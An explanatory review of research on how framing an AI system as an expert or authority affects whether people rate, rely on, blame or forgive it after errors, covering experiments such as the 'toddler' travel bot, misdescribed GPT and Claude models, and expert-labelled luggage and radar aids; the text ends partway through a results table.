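# How presenting an AI system as an authority changes public tolerance of its errors

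## Authority, expectation and tolerance of error

The framing of an AI system is its name, description and public presentation, as distinct from what it can do. Two companies may offer very similar programs, one as a scientific instrument or expert adviser and the other as an assistant for conversation. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and law have asked whether that choice affects how people rate a program after it makes a mistake, whether they keep using it, whom they blame and whether they want it withdrawn.

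In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed some participants a chatbot's wrong answer to a school physics question: what is the acceleration of a 2 kg block pushed across a frictionless surface by a force of 4 newtons? The correct answer is force divided by mass, or 2 metres per second squared. The chatbot named Newton's second law but got it backwards, multiplying the two numbers to get 8. The same answer could appear, word for word, on two websites, one describing its program as "a model for science" and the other as "a chat assistant".

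A reader might judge the science model more harshly for the error, since a tool for science ought to manage school physics. Psychologists call this contrast. People judge a system by the gap between what its maker promised and how it performs, so a higher promise leads to a lower rating. But a reader might also judge the science model more leniently, thinking that such a model is generally sound and this was a slip. This is assimilation, where people judge a system in line with what its maker promised, so a higher promise leads to a higher rating. Both reactions are reasonable, and experimenters have spent decades studying when each one prevails.

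### Fluent and wrong

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It produces an answer by predicting repeatedly, adding each result to the text so far. A sentence that reads like a physics solution can be a likely continuation of a physics question even if it is false. A false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a citation to an article that nobody wrote, is usually called a hallucination. Developers have made hallucinations less common through further training and by connecting models to search engines and calculators, but they have not eliminated them.

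Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used a chatbot at least monthly in May 2025, and 81% said they had come across false or inaccurate answers in the previous 30 days. Most of them said this happened "sometimes" or "rarely", and the average rating for accuracy was 3.39 out of 5. Models have improved considerably since then, so the rate is probably out of date. It also doesn't measure how often chatbots actually made errors, because users can't report false answers they believed.

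People often don't notice a chatbot's errors, so the question of tolerating them doesn't arise. In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues showed each participant one chatbot answer, right or wrong, about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Participants had to look at the answer for at least 30 seconds before rating its accuracy. Correct answers averaged 3.78 out of 5 and incorrect ones 3.63.

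Framing and capability can change independently. A company can rename last year's model and present it as a medical expert, or replace the model behind a familiar name without telling anyone. In the market, though, the two tend to change together, because a product for doctors may well search medical journals where a general chatbot does not. Framing also affects which questions people ask. A "model for science" will get more science questions than a chat assistant, so the public will see a different set of mistakes from it even if the two programs are identical.

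### Authority cues

An authority cue is anything that suggests a source deserves deference, and the most obvious one is the source's name. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 29% of people across six countries trusted ChatGPT and 12% trusted Copilot, even though Microsoft built Copilot on models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The comparison is imperfect because the products differ in other ways and far fewer people know the smaller brands. Still, people clearly associate a name with a reputation, and a name with "science" or "med" in it evokes the reputation of a whole field.

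Makers also compare their systems with professionals. The claim that skin-cancer software performs as well as a clinician, for example, is partly true. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, cite pooled evidence that such programs match or beat non-expert clinicians on curated sets of test images, but that their results vary a lot between datasets and settings. Calling the software "as good as a doctor" omits this variation.

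An official host can make a chatbot seem authoritative without making any claim about it. If a chatbot explains a landlord's duties on a start-up's website, a tenant may wonder who checked the explanation. If the same chatbot gives the same explanation on a city government's website, under the city's seal, the tenant has some reason to assume that the city's lawyers checked it.

Footnotes, links and reference lists suggest that research took place. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said that a link makes it seem "they actually went in and did research". The same person had followed such links to websites that did not exist.

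The last cue is a confident tone. In the experiment, some participants read plant-care advice that opened with "Plant experts agree", and others read the same advice with a warning that few sources listed these instructions. A confident tone is useful to a reader only if the source is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a forecaster who is 90% sure should be right nine times in ten. In this experiment, the tone was no guide to accuracy because the researchers attached both high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike.

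Such cues had little effect in this study. When confident wording was pooled with other signals of confidence, such as a label or a percentage, participants rated high-confidence answers 3.77 for accuracy and low-confidence ones 3.62. The choice among labels, percentages and source icons explained well under 1% of the variation in trust, and answers with these additions often did no better than answers without them. But each participant saw only one screenshot from an unnamed chatbot, whereas a real product may launch with a scientific name and a list of professional endorsements. The result suggests that small cues have little effect in isolation, but it is weak evidence about the effect of several combined.

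### Four measures of tolerance

Error tolerance is how much error people accept before they rate a system lower, stop using it, blame someone or want it withdrawn. Each is a separate measure. Ratings are the easiest to collect, and most experiments measure only those. Reliance means acting on a system's output, rather than just saying one trusts it. People may blame a harm on the maker, the host, the user or the machine itself. Demands for withdrawal come from users and from journalists, professional bodies and regulators who may never have used the product.

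Reactions to the same system can differ widely, as in this hypothetical case. A state health department puts a drug-interaction checker on its website, where it answers 100,000 questions a month. It gets 99.5% of them right, which leaves 500 wrong answers a month, 20 of them dangerous. Users rate it 4.7 stars out of 5, because nearly all of them got a quick, correct answer and most who got a wrong one never found out. Local pharmacists check its output against a reference work, catch a few of the errors and stop relying on it. When a wrong answer puts a patient in hospital, the family has never heard of the software company and blames the health department, whose seal was on the page.

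The regulator wants the checker taken down because it counts injuries, and 20 dangerous answers a month could cause many. It will also look at the checker's intended use, which is the purpose the maker states for the product and often determines the maker's legal duties. This maker advertised advice for patients about their medicines. A general chatbot with the same error rate might face no such inquiry.

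Real surveys show a milder version of the same split. Pew Research Center's *From diagnoses to treatments why Americans use AI chatbots for health* (2026) found that nearly all users of chatbots for health consider the information at least somewhat helpful. Pew's earlier *Users of social media and AI chatbots for health information* found that users were more likely to call the chatbots convenient than accurate. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly half called them very convenient and 18% rated them extremely or very accurate. Wording accounts for part of the difference between "nearly all" and 18%, since "at least somewhat" is a lower bar than "extremely or very", but the gap between convenience and accuracy is harder to explain that way. A survey that asked only about helpfulness would therefore make the public seem very tolerant of errors.

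Stated trust is also a poor guide to whether people check answers. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*, a summary of the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 44% of people who use chatbots for news trust that news, and only 4% regularly click through to the original sources. If distrust led to checking, the second figure ought to be much higher, so many people seem to use answers they doubt.

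### What people expect before anyone describes a product

People already have expectations of AI when they encounter a description of it. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to collect these expectations. The researchers recruited 12,933 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024, roughly a thousand in each of twelve months, and asked them, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" Participants answered by completing the sentence "AI is like … because …". After removing answers that looked machine-written, the researchers sorted the remaining 11,790 metaphors into 20 groups, first with software and then by hand.

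People most often compared AI to a tool or a brain (10% each), followed by a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%), a robot (8%) and a computer (7%). Only 3% compared it to a teacher, professor or mentor, and 1% to a god.

Many of the reasons people gave imply an expected error rate, which makes them more useful here than the counts. One participant wrote that "AI is like a professor because it always has the answer". Another described a personal assistant who gets things right most of the time, and a third described an uncle who is right half the time and has a lot to say. Some theories of automation assume that people have a perfect automation schema, a belief that machines hardly ever err, and that trust therefore collapses when one does. The professor metaphor fits this belief, but the other two don't, nor does the fact that four out of five chatbot users have recently caught one in a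 mistake. The schema therefore looks like a doubtful default for chatbots, whatever was true of autopilots and calculators. An expert framing might bring it back, which is one way the framing could affect tolerance of errors.

Over the period, the share of metaphors that treated AI as human-like also rose by 34%, and warmth rose by 41%, as people compared AI more often with teachers, friends and assistants and less often with computers and search engines. Competence fell by 8%. Cheng and colleagues took these scores from the wording, for example by measuring how close each metaphor was to lists of words for ability and inability, so the decline reflects how people talked about AI rather than a rating of its performance. People whose metaphors implied more warmth and competence reported more trust. Demographics and frequency of use explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors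 and their scores raised this to 21%. The correlation could run either way, since people who already trust AI may choose more favourable metaphors.

In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction. In the full list of answers from Pew Research Center (2026), 3% named search engines and 1% named medicine and health care. The earlier survey asked a different question, about metaphors, so the two don't form a trend, but in both only a minority pictured AI as an expert instrument. If "AI" means any one thing to most Americans now, it is something close to a chat assistant, and a maker who presents a system as a scientific authority is asking them to set that picture aside.

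Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information* reports that 65% of people who get health information from doctors and other providers call it extremely or very accurate. The figure comes from the same Pew survey as the 18% for chatbots. Presenting a chatbot as having a doctor's standing invites people to compare it with the higher figure.

### What would count as evidence

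Comparing real products cannot show whether framing itself changes people's tolerance of errors. Meta withdrew its science model Galactica within days in November 2022, while OpenAI's ChatGPT, released later that month, stayed online. But the two differed in far more than their descriptions. An experiment can isolate the effect of framing by keeping the system and its errors the same and randomly assigning people to different descriptions. Participants also have to notice the errors, or the study will measure how easily they are misled instead of how much error they tolerate.

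The result can also depend on whether researchers compare ratings after an error or the drop in ratings. Suppose people rate the chat assistant 3.5 out of 5 when it is right and 2.5 after an error, and rate the science model 4.2 and 2.8. The science model still has the higher rating after an error, although its larger drop, 1.4 points against 1.0, can look like harsher judgment. This pattern is compatible with assimilation. Contrast in the full sense requires the science model's rating to fall below 2.5. Studies that report only the loss of trust can't distinguish assimilation from contrast.

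*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes close to a direct test of whether presenting an AI system as an authority changes tolerance of its errors. The researchers randomly assigned people to watch a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch nothing. The videos shared a narrator, an introduction and a conclusion. In a first study of 470 people, those who saw the tool video reported more trust than those who saw the companion video (4.77 against 4.31 on a seven-point scale). In a second study, 604 people answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictitious system called Theta, whose answers were wrong half the time and contradicted themselves half the time. Participants gave the same answer as Theta in 74% to 77% of cases,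 whichever video they had seen.

So the videos affected people's beliefs about the model but had no detectable effect on their overall reliance on it. The exception was when Theta contradicted itself. People who had watched the machine video then went along with it 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants. Participants could rarely tell that an answer was false, because Chen and colleagues had chosen questions outside common knowledge, but anyone could spot a contradiction. This hints that framing affects reliance mainly when people can see a fault. However, none of the videos presented the model as an expert.

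Ventura and colleagues compared the effects of descriptions and experience more directly. They gave 418 UK adults one of five introductions to a skin-lesion program, from minimal information to a demonstration of its weaknesses, and then one of five sets of 15 cases in which the program did better or worse. On average, the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how closely trust in each case matched the program's actual performance, and the introduction added about 3%. But performance differed between the sets by design, so the match would differ even if participants paid no attention. For the trust ratings themselves, the figures were nearly equal, at 6.4% and 5.4%. Participants also weren't given the correct answers, so they could only guess which predictions were wrong.

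In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants learned whether the chatbot had been right. In the groups that had seen some signal of confidence, trust then rose by about 0.5 points on the five-point scale for correct answers and fell by 1.4 for incorrect ones. The type of label or source icon no longer made a detectable difference to trust. If a full expert framing works like a badge under an answer, then the error causes nearly all the loss of trust and the description hardly any. But a badge is a weaker promise of accuracy than a full expert framing, and people may well forgive an error more easily when they were promised less.

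## How a stronger claim changes judgments of the same performance

In each of two experiments, people used the same system but were given different descriptions of it. In the 2020 experiment, people who had expected little of the system rated it higher after using it than people who had expected a lot, but the 2026 experiment found the opposite.

### Two rival predictions

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) reports the earlier experiment, which tested contrast against assimilation. Both ideas go back to a 1958 paper by the psychologists Muzafer Sherif, Daniel Taub and Carl Hovland, who had people lift a reference weight and judge how heavy a series of other weights felt. People's judgments shifted towards the reference when it was close to the heaviest weight in the series (assimilation), but the same weights felt lighter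 when the reference was much heavier (contrast).

People judge a product against its description, much as they judge a weight against a reference weight. Assimilation can happen because someone who expects an excellent travel agent reads a vague answer charitably and may not notice a modest shortfall. Contrast requires people to notice the shortfall. If a chatbot's answers deserve 7 out of 10 and the maker has promised 9, assimilation might pull the rating up to 8 and contrast might push it down to 6.

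Each prediction already had some support. Khadpe and colleagues cite a study in which people rated an interactive system higher after reading a positive review of it and lower after reading a negative one. *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) summarises older marketing research that supports the other prediction. In that research, inflated expectations left customers dissatisfied, and a good experience after very low expectations made them happier.

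### A travel bot modelled on a toddler

Khadpe and colleagues told four groups of participants that a bot was "modeled after" some kind of person, and gave a fifth group no description. They had chosen the descriptions by asking other people to rate candidates for competence and warmth, which many psychologists regard as the two main dimensions on which people judge each other. The raters saw a "trained professional travel assistant" as competent and warm, a "shrewd travel executive" as competent and cold, a "toddler" as incompetent and warm, and an "inexperienced teenager" as incompetent and cold.

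Participants then planned a holiday with the bot by text chat, comparing trips from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris and choosing a hotel and two flights. The bot was really one of five customer-support workers, answering from a database of hotels and flights. The workers didn't know which description a participant had seen, and the researchers assigned them at random, so no group should have got better service. The researchers dropped 13 people who suspected they were talking to a human, leaving 140 participants.

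| Average rating out of 5 | Toddler or teenager | Executive or professional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to adopt, after the chat | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Desire to cooperate, after the chat | 4.39 | 3.69 |

The ranking reversed, which is a full contrast effect. People who had expected less of the bot had a higher opinion of it afterwards and were more eager to keep using it.

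Describing the bot as warm had the opposite effect, making people more willing to cooperate with it (4.23 against 3.85). They also wrote more words to it and stayed about four minutes longer, but warmth had no detectable effect on whether they would adopt it. "Chat assistant" probably sounds warmer and less competent than "model for science", so on these results both differences would favour the chat assistant.

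However, the competence result is good evidence only that underselling a bot can raise its ratings. It provides little evidence about overselling. Average usability ratings exceeded expectations in both groups, by 1.61 points for the toddler and teenager descriptions and by 0.48 for the executive and professional ones. The executive and professional descriptions also barely raised expectations. People given those descriptions expected a usability of 3.10, compared with 2.99 among people given no description. The experiment therefore mostly compares an undersold bot with one that people approached much as they would have anyway.

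A follow-up experiment had a similar result. Khadpe and colleagues added a "middle schooler", a "young student" and a "recent graduate" between the toddler and the professional, with 20 people for each description. Average intention to adopt was 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for the young student, 3.45 for the recent graduate and 3.35 for the professional. The toddler's average was significantly higher than those three, and no other difference was statistically significant. People who used the bot without any description placed it afterwards at about the level of a recent graduate. "Trained professional" was therefore a mild exaggeration, and its average was 0.1 points below the recent graduate's, a difference that could easily be chance.

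Ranjay Krishna, one of the researchers, drew a much broader conclusion in Stanford HAI's *How to Build a Likable Chatbot*, writing that if an agent projects high competence, "no matter how competent the agent actually is, people will view it negatively". But the experiment included only one level of actual competence, that of a capable human, and people still rated the "competent" bots 3.58 out of 5 for usability.

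A developer who undersells a system risks putting people off trying it. In their third study, Khadpe and colleagues showed 80 new people one of the four original descriptions, without letting them use the system, and asked whether they would try it and keep using it. Interest averaged 2.95 out of 5 for the competent descriptions and 1.5 for the incompetent ones. The professional scored 3.35 and the toddler 1.63. Most people would never have tried the toddler system, so they would not have found out that it was better than they expected.

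The same 80 people also said how likely they were to cooperate with the system and to tolerate its errors. The average of the two answers was again higher for the competent descriptions, at 2.80 compared with 1.58 for the less competent ones. This was the only time in the three studies that Khadpe and colleagues asked directly about tolerating errors. The participants were predicting their reactions without having seen any errors, and the average mixes tolerance with cooperation. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that people hold competent-sounding systems to a harsher standard.

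### Language models under better and worse names

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 Americans one of six real language models each, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Participants first read a page with a model's name, its release year and its scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, alongside those of other models in the same family. A third of participants read about the model they were going to use, another third read about a stronger one, and the rest read about a weaker one. A person in the oversold group might use GPT-3.5 and believe it was GPT-5.

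Everyone did three tasks with the model. They tried to recreate a target picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny phrases from strings of letters. One high-scoring phrase for the letters B, L, M, P and F was "Book Lovers Mourn Poor Films".

Before starting, oversold users rated the model's expected usefulness and ease of use at 4.21 out of 5, compared with 4.05 for users who saw an accurate page and 3.96 for undersold users. Their ratings of its intelligence, in the same order, were 5.46, 5.33 and 4.79 out of 7. After the three tasks, the oversold users' ratings had fallen and the undersold users' ratings had risen. Accurately informed users' ratings also fell slightly, so even the accurate page led people to expect a little more than they felt they got. According to Morabito and colleagues, the gap between the groups narrowed, but oversold users still rated the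 model more favourably, a pattern known as assimilation.

The researchers also found a dose-response relationship, with larger misdescriptions going with larger changes in ratings. A model described as one step above its true level received lower ratings, and a model described as two steps above received lower ratings still, even after the researchers controlled for which model people had used.

That relationship offers only limited support for assimilation because it concerns changes in rating. Even if the description had no lasting effect and everyone finished at the same rating, the people who started highest would still fall furthest. Morabito and colleagues chart how far each group moved but don't give each group's average final rating, so the size of the remaining gap is unclear.

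The study's design makes the remaining gap more credible. No page could oversell the strongest model or undersell the weakest, so users whose model was oversold had weaker models on average. If they still came away with the better impression, the description more than made up for the weaker model.

The page also changed how people worked. In the letter task, oversold users sent more and shorter messages in quick succession. Undersold users wrote more messages that the researchers classed as collaborative, such as "I liked the animal theme, keep that but make it funnier", rather than as bare commands, such as "Try again". Oversold users' final phrases were also closer to the model's wording, with a similarity of 0.32 against 0.17, where 1 would be identical. People apparently expected a strong model to do the job alone and a weak one to need help.

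Stronger models produced better work, but the description made no significant difference to the quality of the results. GPT-5 did the scoring, and its scores agreed only weakly with those of human raters (a correlation of about 0.30), though the humans agreed with one another no better. Since the same scores did separate strong models from weak ones, a large effect of the description would probably have shown up, but a small one could have gone unnoticed.

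The quality of the work also did not predict how a user's opinion of the model changed. The change was predicted by whether the model had met the user's expectations and whether the user had grown more confident in working with it. On the letter task, undersold users were more likely to report that the model had exceeded their expectations. Contrast depends on this comparison between expectation and performance, yet the study's overall result favours assimilation. Users noticed the gap between promise and performance but only partly corrected for it.

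### A learner who takes the promise seriously

Correcting only part of the way can be perfectly reasonable, because a maker's description is evidence too. Imagine two users of the same question-answering system. One has read that it is right 98% of the time and the other that it is right 80% of the time. Each gives the description as much weight as ten answers they had checked themselves. Their estimate of its accuracy at any point is then:

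(10 × promised accuracy + right answers seen) ÷ (10 + all answers seen)

Both users now check ten answers and find eight right and two wrong. The user who expected 98% now has an estimate of (9.8 + 8) / 20, or 89%. The user who expected 80% has (8 + 8) / 20, which is still 80%. The oversold system's rating has fallen nine points but remains nine points above the other's.

The promise matters less as users see more answers. After 100 answers with 80 right, the estimates are 81.6% and 80%. The estimates never reverse order, because the two users start from different estimates but give the same evidence the same weight. The gap between them is always the original 18 points multiplied by 10 ÷ (10 + answers seen), which shrinks towards zero but can't become negative. The model produces Morabito's result but can't produce Khadpe's reversal, so the travel-bot participants must have been judging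 in some other way.

Perhaps their ratings also included a reaction to the gap between promised and observed accuracy. Suppose users subtract some fraction of that shortfall from their estimate. For a user who expected 98% and saw 80%, the shortfall is 18 points. If the fraction is one half, the penalty is nine points and the two systems tie at 80. Any larger fraction gives the oversold system the lower rating. After 100 answers, a fraction of about one eleventh would be enough for a tie, because by then the promise raises the estimate so little. If annoyance at a broken promise lasts, contrast should become more likely the longer people use a system, but if it wears off faster than the promise's effect on the estimate, assimilation should persist. Neither experiment ran for more than one session, so they don't establish which happens.

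Another explanation, which doesn't require annoyance, is that people may give some descriptions more weight than others. Someone who is told that an AI is like a toddler and then sees it compare flights to Berlin has good reason to ignore the description, whereas "trained professional" fits well enough to keep. Suppose, for illustration, that the chat on its own deserved 4.2 out of 5 for usability. Khadpe's final ratings would then follow if people gave the low-competence descriptions about 10% of the weight in their judgment and the high-competence ones about 56%. That is a large difference, but the chat also contradicted the low-competence descriptions much more than the high-competence ones.

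Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested a situation close to the two-user example in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. In their first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events would want to see their dates again, and could revise each prediction after seeing a computer model's. Some people read that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate, and others got no figure. Halfway through, everyone learned that the model had been right 80% of the time. The stated figure still affected how much people said they trusted the model and how often they switched to its answer, but less than before, as the formula predicts.

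The formula did not fit the results when the model did badly. In a version where the model was right only 55% of the time in the first half, its stated accuracy had at most a very small effect afterwards. The formula gives stated accuracy the same weight however the model performs, so people must have been disregarding a figure that their experience had contradicted. They did not disregard it after a perfect first half, when the stated accuracy still mattered. This counts against the idea that Khadpe's participants simply ignored the toddler description, unless the mismatch between that description and an ability to book flights is much more obvious than the mismatch between a stated accuracy of 60% and a perfect record.

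Yin and colleagues also noticed that people tended to trust the model more after learning that it had beaten their own score, except when its accuracy fell far below the stated figure. People seem to have penalized the model for falling short of the claim, but this pattern comes from an exploratory analysis, not a preregistered prediction.

### Where the mistakes were

Khadpe and colleagues conclude that users "are less forgiving of high competence systems making mistakes". This is an interpretation, because they didn't plant a mistake and compare reactions to it, as experimenters have done with expert-labelled decision aids. Their hidden operators performed at human level, and the closest thing to a planned fault was an apology when someone asked for information outside the database. In one conversation they print, a participant who expected little of the bot asks about checked luggage and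 hotel amenities, gets apologies, and later reports a strong intention to adopt it. They didn't compare how people reacted to such gaps when the bot was described differently.

Morabito and colleagues didn't plant mistakes either, so people with different models saw different errors. Much of the work was also a matter of taste, and users may judge a weak joke quite differently from a false statement.

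Kocielnik and colleagues controlled errors more tightly. They built an email assistant that highlighted sentences asking for a meeting and made it err on 10 of 20 emails. People in earlier tests had expected it to be right about 75% of the time, so it was almost certain to disappoint. One version highlighted eight sentences wrongly and missed two requests, while the other highlighted two wrongly and missed eight. Users rated the first version's accuracy at 7.09 out of 10 and the second's at 5.75, although both were right half the time. The researchers' explanation is that a user can ignore a stray highlight but has to deal with a missed meeting by hand.

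The researchers also tried to lower users' expectations in advance. Some users saw a gauge showing 50% accuracy, some saw examples of the assistant's decisions, and some got a slider for choosing between more and fewer detections. Together, these measures raised acceptance of the version that missed requests from 4.56 to 5.23 out of 7. They made no significant difference for the version that raised false alarms, which had roughly met expectations without them.

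This supports the contrast explanation, and the system being judged really did fail. Preparing people helped only where they would otherwise have been let down. But the slider had the clearest effect, and it may have worked by giving people a sense of control rather than by lowering their expectations. The gauge came closest to testing a lower promise alone, and its effect was only marginally significant in a comparison of 16 people with 23. Telling people the accuracy frankly may not lower their expectations very far. In a preliminary study, people who had seen the 50% gauge still rated the assistant's likely accuracy at 6.77 out of 10, compared with 7.92 for people who hadn't.

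### What could reconcile the results

The 1958 weight study suggests that the direction of the effect may depend on the distance between the promise and the performance. A toddler is far from a competent travel agent, and a 50% success rate is well short of the 75% that people expected. In both cases the lower promise led to the better rating. Adjacent generations of GPT or Claude are closer together, and there the higher promise led to the better rating. The travel-bot follow-up also fits, since only the most extreme description made a clear difference. Morabito's widest mismatches fit less well. Presenting GPT-3.5 as GPT-5 is a large exaggeration, but the researchers report a larger correction there and no reversal.

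The descriptions also differed in kind. Presenting a system as "GPT-5" with a row of scores makes a claim about its rank, which users can average with their own experience. Calling it a "toddler" gives it a role, which may change the standard people apply. Someone who rates a toddler's travel planning at 4 out of 5 may partly mean that it was very good for a toddler. An expert framing also assigns a role, so the travel bot would be better evidence of its effects, except that calling the bot "professional" was hardly an exaggeration.

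The choice of measure seems to matter less between these two experiments. Khadpe's reversal appeared for both usability and intention to adopt, and Morabito's result held for both usefulness and intelligence. The choice matters more across the wider literature. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told some people that an adaptive AI would support them in a word puzzle. Those people expected to do better and afterwards felt that they had, but their error rate did not change.

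Sometimes the description doesn't change even people's impressions. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary mouse. In some rounds they told the students that AI was correcting the cursor, or that a sensor was reading their body signals to improve it. The students expected to perform better with this help, but their speed, accuracy and later ratings of effort and usability were no different from those in the plain round. A sample of 28 could easily miss a small effect. The description may also have had little influence because a mouse gives feedback with every click and most people have used one for years. It may matter more when people judge a chatbot's answer to an unfamiliar medical question, because they have little feedback or experience to go on.

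The dates of the two main experiments may also help explain why their results differed. Each took a single sitting, so length of use is unlikely to be the reason. In 2020, a bot that could hold a sensible conversation about hotels was a surprise, and people given no description of it expected a usability of about 3 out of 5. By the time of Morabito's experiment, even users who believed they had an old model rated its usefulness and ease of use at almost 4. The questions differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the later users clearly had less room to be pleasantly surprised.

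Morabito and colleagues found that neither frequency of chatbot use nor comfort with AI changed the description's effect. If familiarity with AI were the reason, the effect should have been smaller among heavy users. But the researchers didn't ask what people already thought of the particular models named, and a regular user of GPT-5 may well have had doubts about a "GPT-5" that wrote like GPT-3.5.

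## How people react when an expert machine errs, compared with an expert person

The travel-bot and GPT experiments varied how a system was described but did not control its mistakes. Human-factors psychologists, who study how people work with equipment, had already controlled both in simulations of airport security and military surveillance. They told people that an adviser was an expert or a novice, set how often it would be wrong, and recorded how often people kept following its advice.

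### Experts and novices at the luggage scanner

Madhavan (2005), in *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, asked people to screen airline luggage with help from an adviser. "Pedigree" means presumed expertise. Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann published a paper with the same design in 2007. Each participant in that study screened 200 simulated bags and had to stop any that held contraband. Participants believed their adviser was either a person or a machine, and either an expert or a novice. These labels were unrelated to the adviser's real accuracy. The advice was right 90% of the time for some participants (about 20 errors) and 70% of the time for others (about 60 errors).

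According to the summary in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality* (Spain, 2009), when automated advisers were right 70% of the time, people at first followed the expert automated adviser more often than the novice one. The difference faded as they learned how accurate the advice was, and by the end they followed the novice more. They also thought the novice was more reliable, although both made errors at the same rate. When the advisers were right 90% of the time, people thought the expert was more reliable.

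Ranking the expert below an equally accurate novice is contrast in the full sense, and it involves real errors. A learner who simply averaged the promise with experience would never do this. The result also fits the idea that contrast needs a wide gap between promise and performance, because one wrong bag in ten is probably close to what people will accept from an expert, while three in ten is probably too many.

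Madhavan also compared machines with people. Participants depended more on a novice machine than on a novice person. But when "expert" machines made errors, participants' compliance with them dropped significantly relative to their compliance with "expert" humans. Compliance is a form of reliance that means acting on an adviser's warning, in this case by stopping the bag.

The participants' stated trust showed no such penalty. They always reported more trust in the machines than in the human advisers, regardless of how they used the advice. From questionnaires alone, a researcher would have concluded that people were content with the expert machine.

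### The belief in perfect machines

The usual explanation for this result is the perfect automation schema, which Dzindolet and colleagues proposed in 2002. As Spain describes it, people expect a machine to perform perfectly, so its errors stand out and they remember them easily. They then underestimate how reliable the machine is, judge it to be worse than themselves, and stop using it even if it is more accurate than they are. People don't judge human advisers this way because they know that humans make mistakes. An expert label should strengthen the reaction against the machine by raising expectations that were already too high.

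A related idea, algorithm aversion, comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) summarises it as people discounting an algorithm's advice after seeing it err, even when it outperforms humans. The last condition is essential. Suppose a screener working alone judges 65% of bags correctly and an aid judges 90% correctly. Over 200 bags, a screener who always follows the aid gets 180 right, while one who abandons it at the start after a conspicuous mistake gets about 130, so algorithm aversion leads to about 50 more errors. But if the aid were right only 60% of the time, abandoning it would be sensible. The drop in compliance with the 70% adviser may therefore have been reasonable, though it is odd that it depended on the label.

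Researchers have since used the term "algorithm aversion" more loosely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) applies it to any rejection of correct algorithmic advice. By that definition, the rate was 45.1% among the general public and 44.4% at West Point, the US military academy. In both groups, algorithm aversion was more common than following wrong advice. But people can reject correct advice without having seen the algorithm fail, so these figures are weak evidence of how people treat a system after an error.

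Some older evidence does not fit the idea that trust collapses when a machine errs. Spain describes a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant with a pump that sometimes malfunctioned. Their trust fell in proportion to the size of the fault and took time to recover after severe faults. Small faults reduced it only slightly, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that a machine either works perfectly or is worthless.

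People have also kept relying on "expert" machines that err. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, cite a 1998 study by Dijkstra and colleagues in which people agreed more with an argument when it came from an "expert system" than when the same argument came from a "human". They add that in a 1999 study by Dijkstra, people kept this preference after seeing the algorithm err. According to Spain, participants in the later study chose sentences in three law cases using an attorney's notes, which were always correct, and an expert system's advice, which was always wrong, and they relied too much on the system. However, laypeople can't easily recognise a bad sentencing recommendation, so the participants may have missed the errors rather than forgiven them. Dijkstra also had no novice system for comparison.

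The schema combines high expectations of automation with the all-or-none belief that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a questionnaire that measures the two separately. They were only weakly correlated, and only all-or-none beliefs predicted how far trust fell after an error. Calling a system an expert clearly raises expectations, but it may not strengthen all-or-none beliefs. If so, the label could raise initial trust without making trust fall further after an error.

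### A target detector with a grand name

The researcher Spain expected an expert system to lose trust faster than a novice system when it made errors, and tested this with 115 students. The students saw simulated radar images for one second each and said whether each one contained an enemy target. The images were moderately distorted in half of the experiment, and so distorted in the other half that the task was very hard.

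Some students read that their aid was called Super Contrast Detector, that the nation's top military research firm had built it, and that the US Department of Defense was using it in the Middle East. Others read that theirs was called Contrast Detector, that a small technical college had built it, and that it had "relatively ineffective" algorithms and poor test results. The two aids were identical. On some trials the aid gave no advice. On the rest, it reported that a target could be present, with 25%, 50% or 75% confidence. It was perfectly calibrated, so at each confidence level a target was present on that percentage of trials. After every decision, students learned whether they had been right.

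Nine students gave the same answer throughout, and Spain removed them. The averages for the 80 remaining students who had an aid were:

| Measure | "Expert" aid | "Novice" aid |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before the task, out of 7 | 4.82 | 3.64 |
| Trust after using the aid, out of 7 | 3.31 | 2.84 |
| Trust in each diagnosis, out of 5 | 2.92 | 2.50 |
| Estimated reliability | 57% | 50% |
| Reported a target when the aid gave advice | 58% | 52% |
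| Reported a target when there was none | 51% | 45% |

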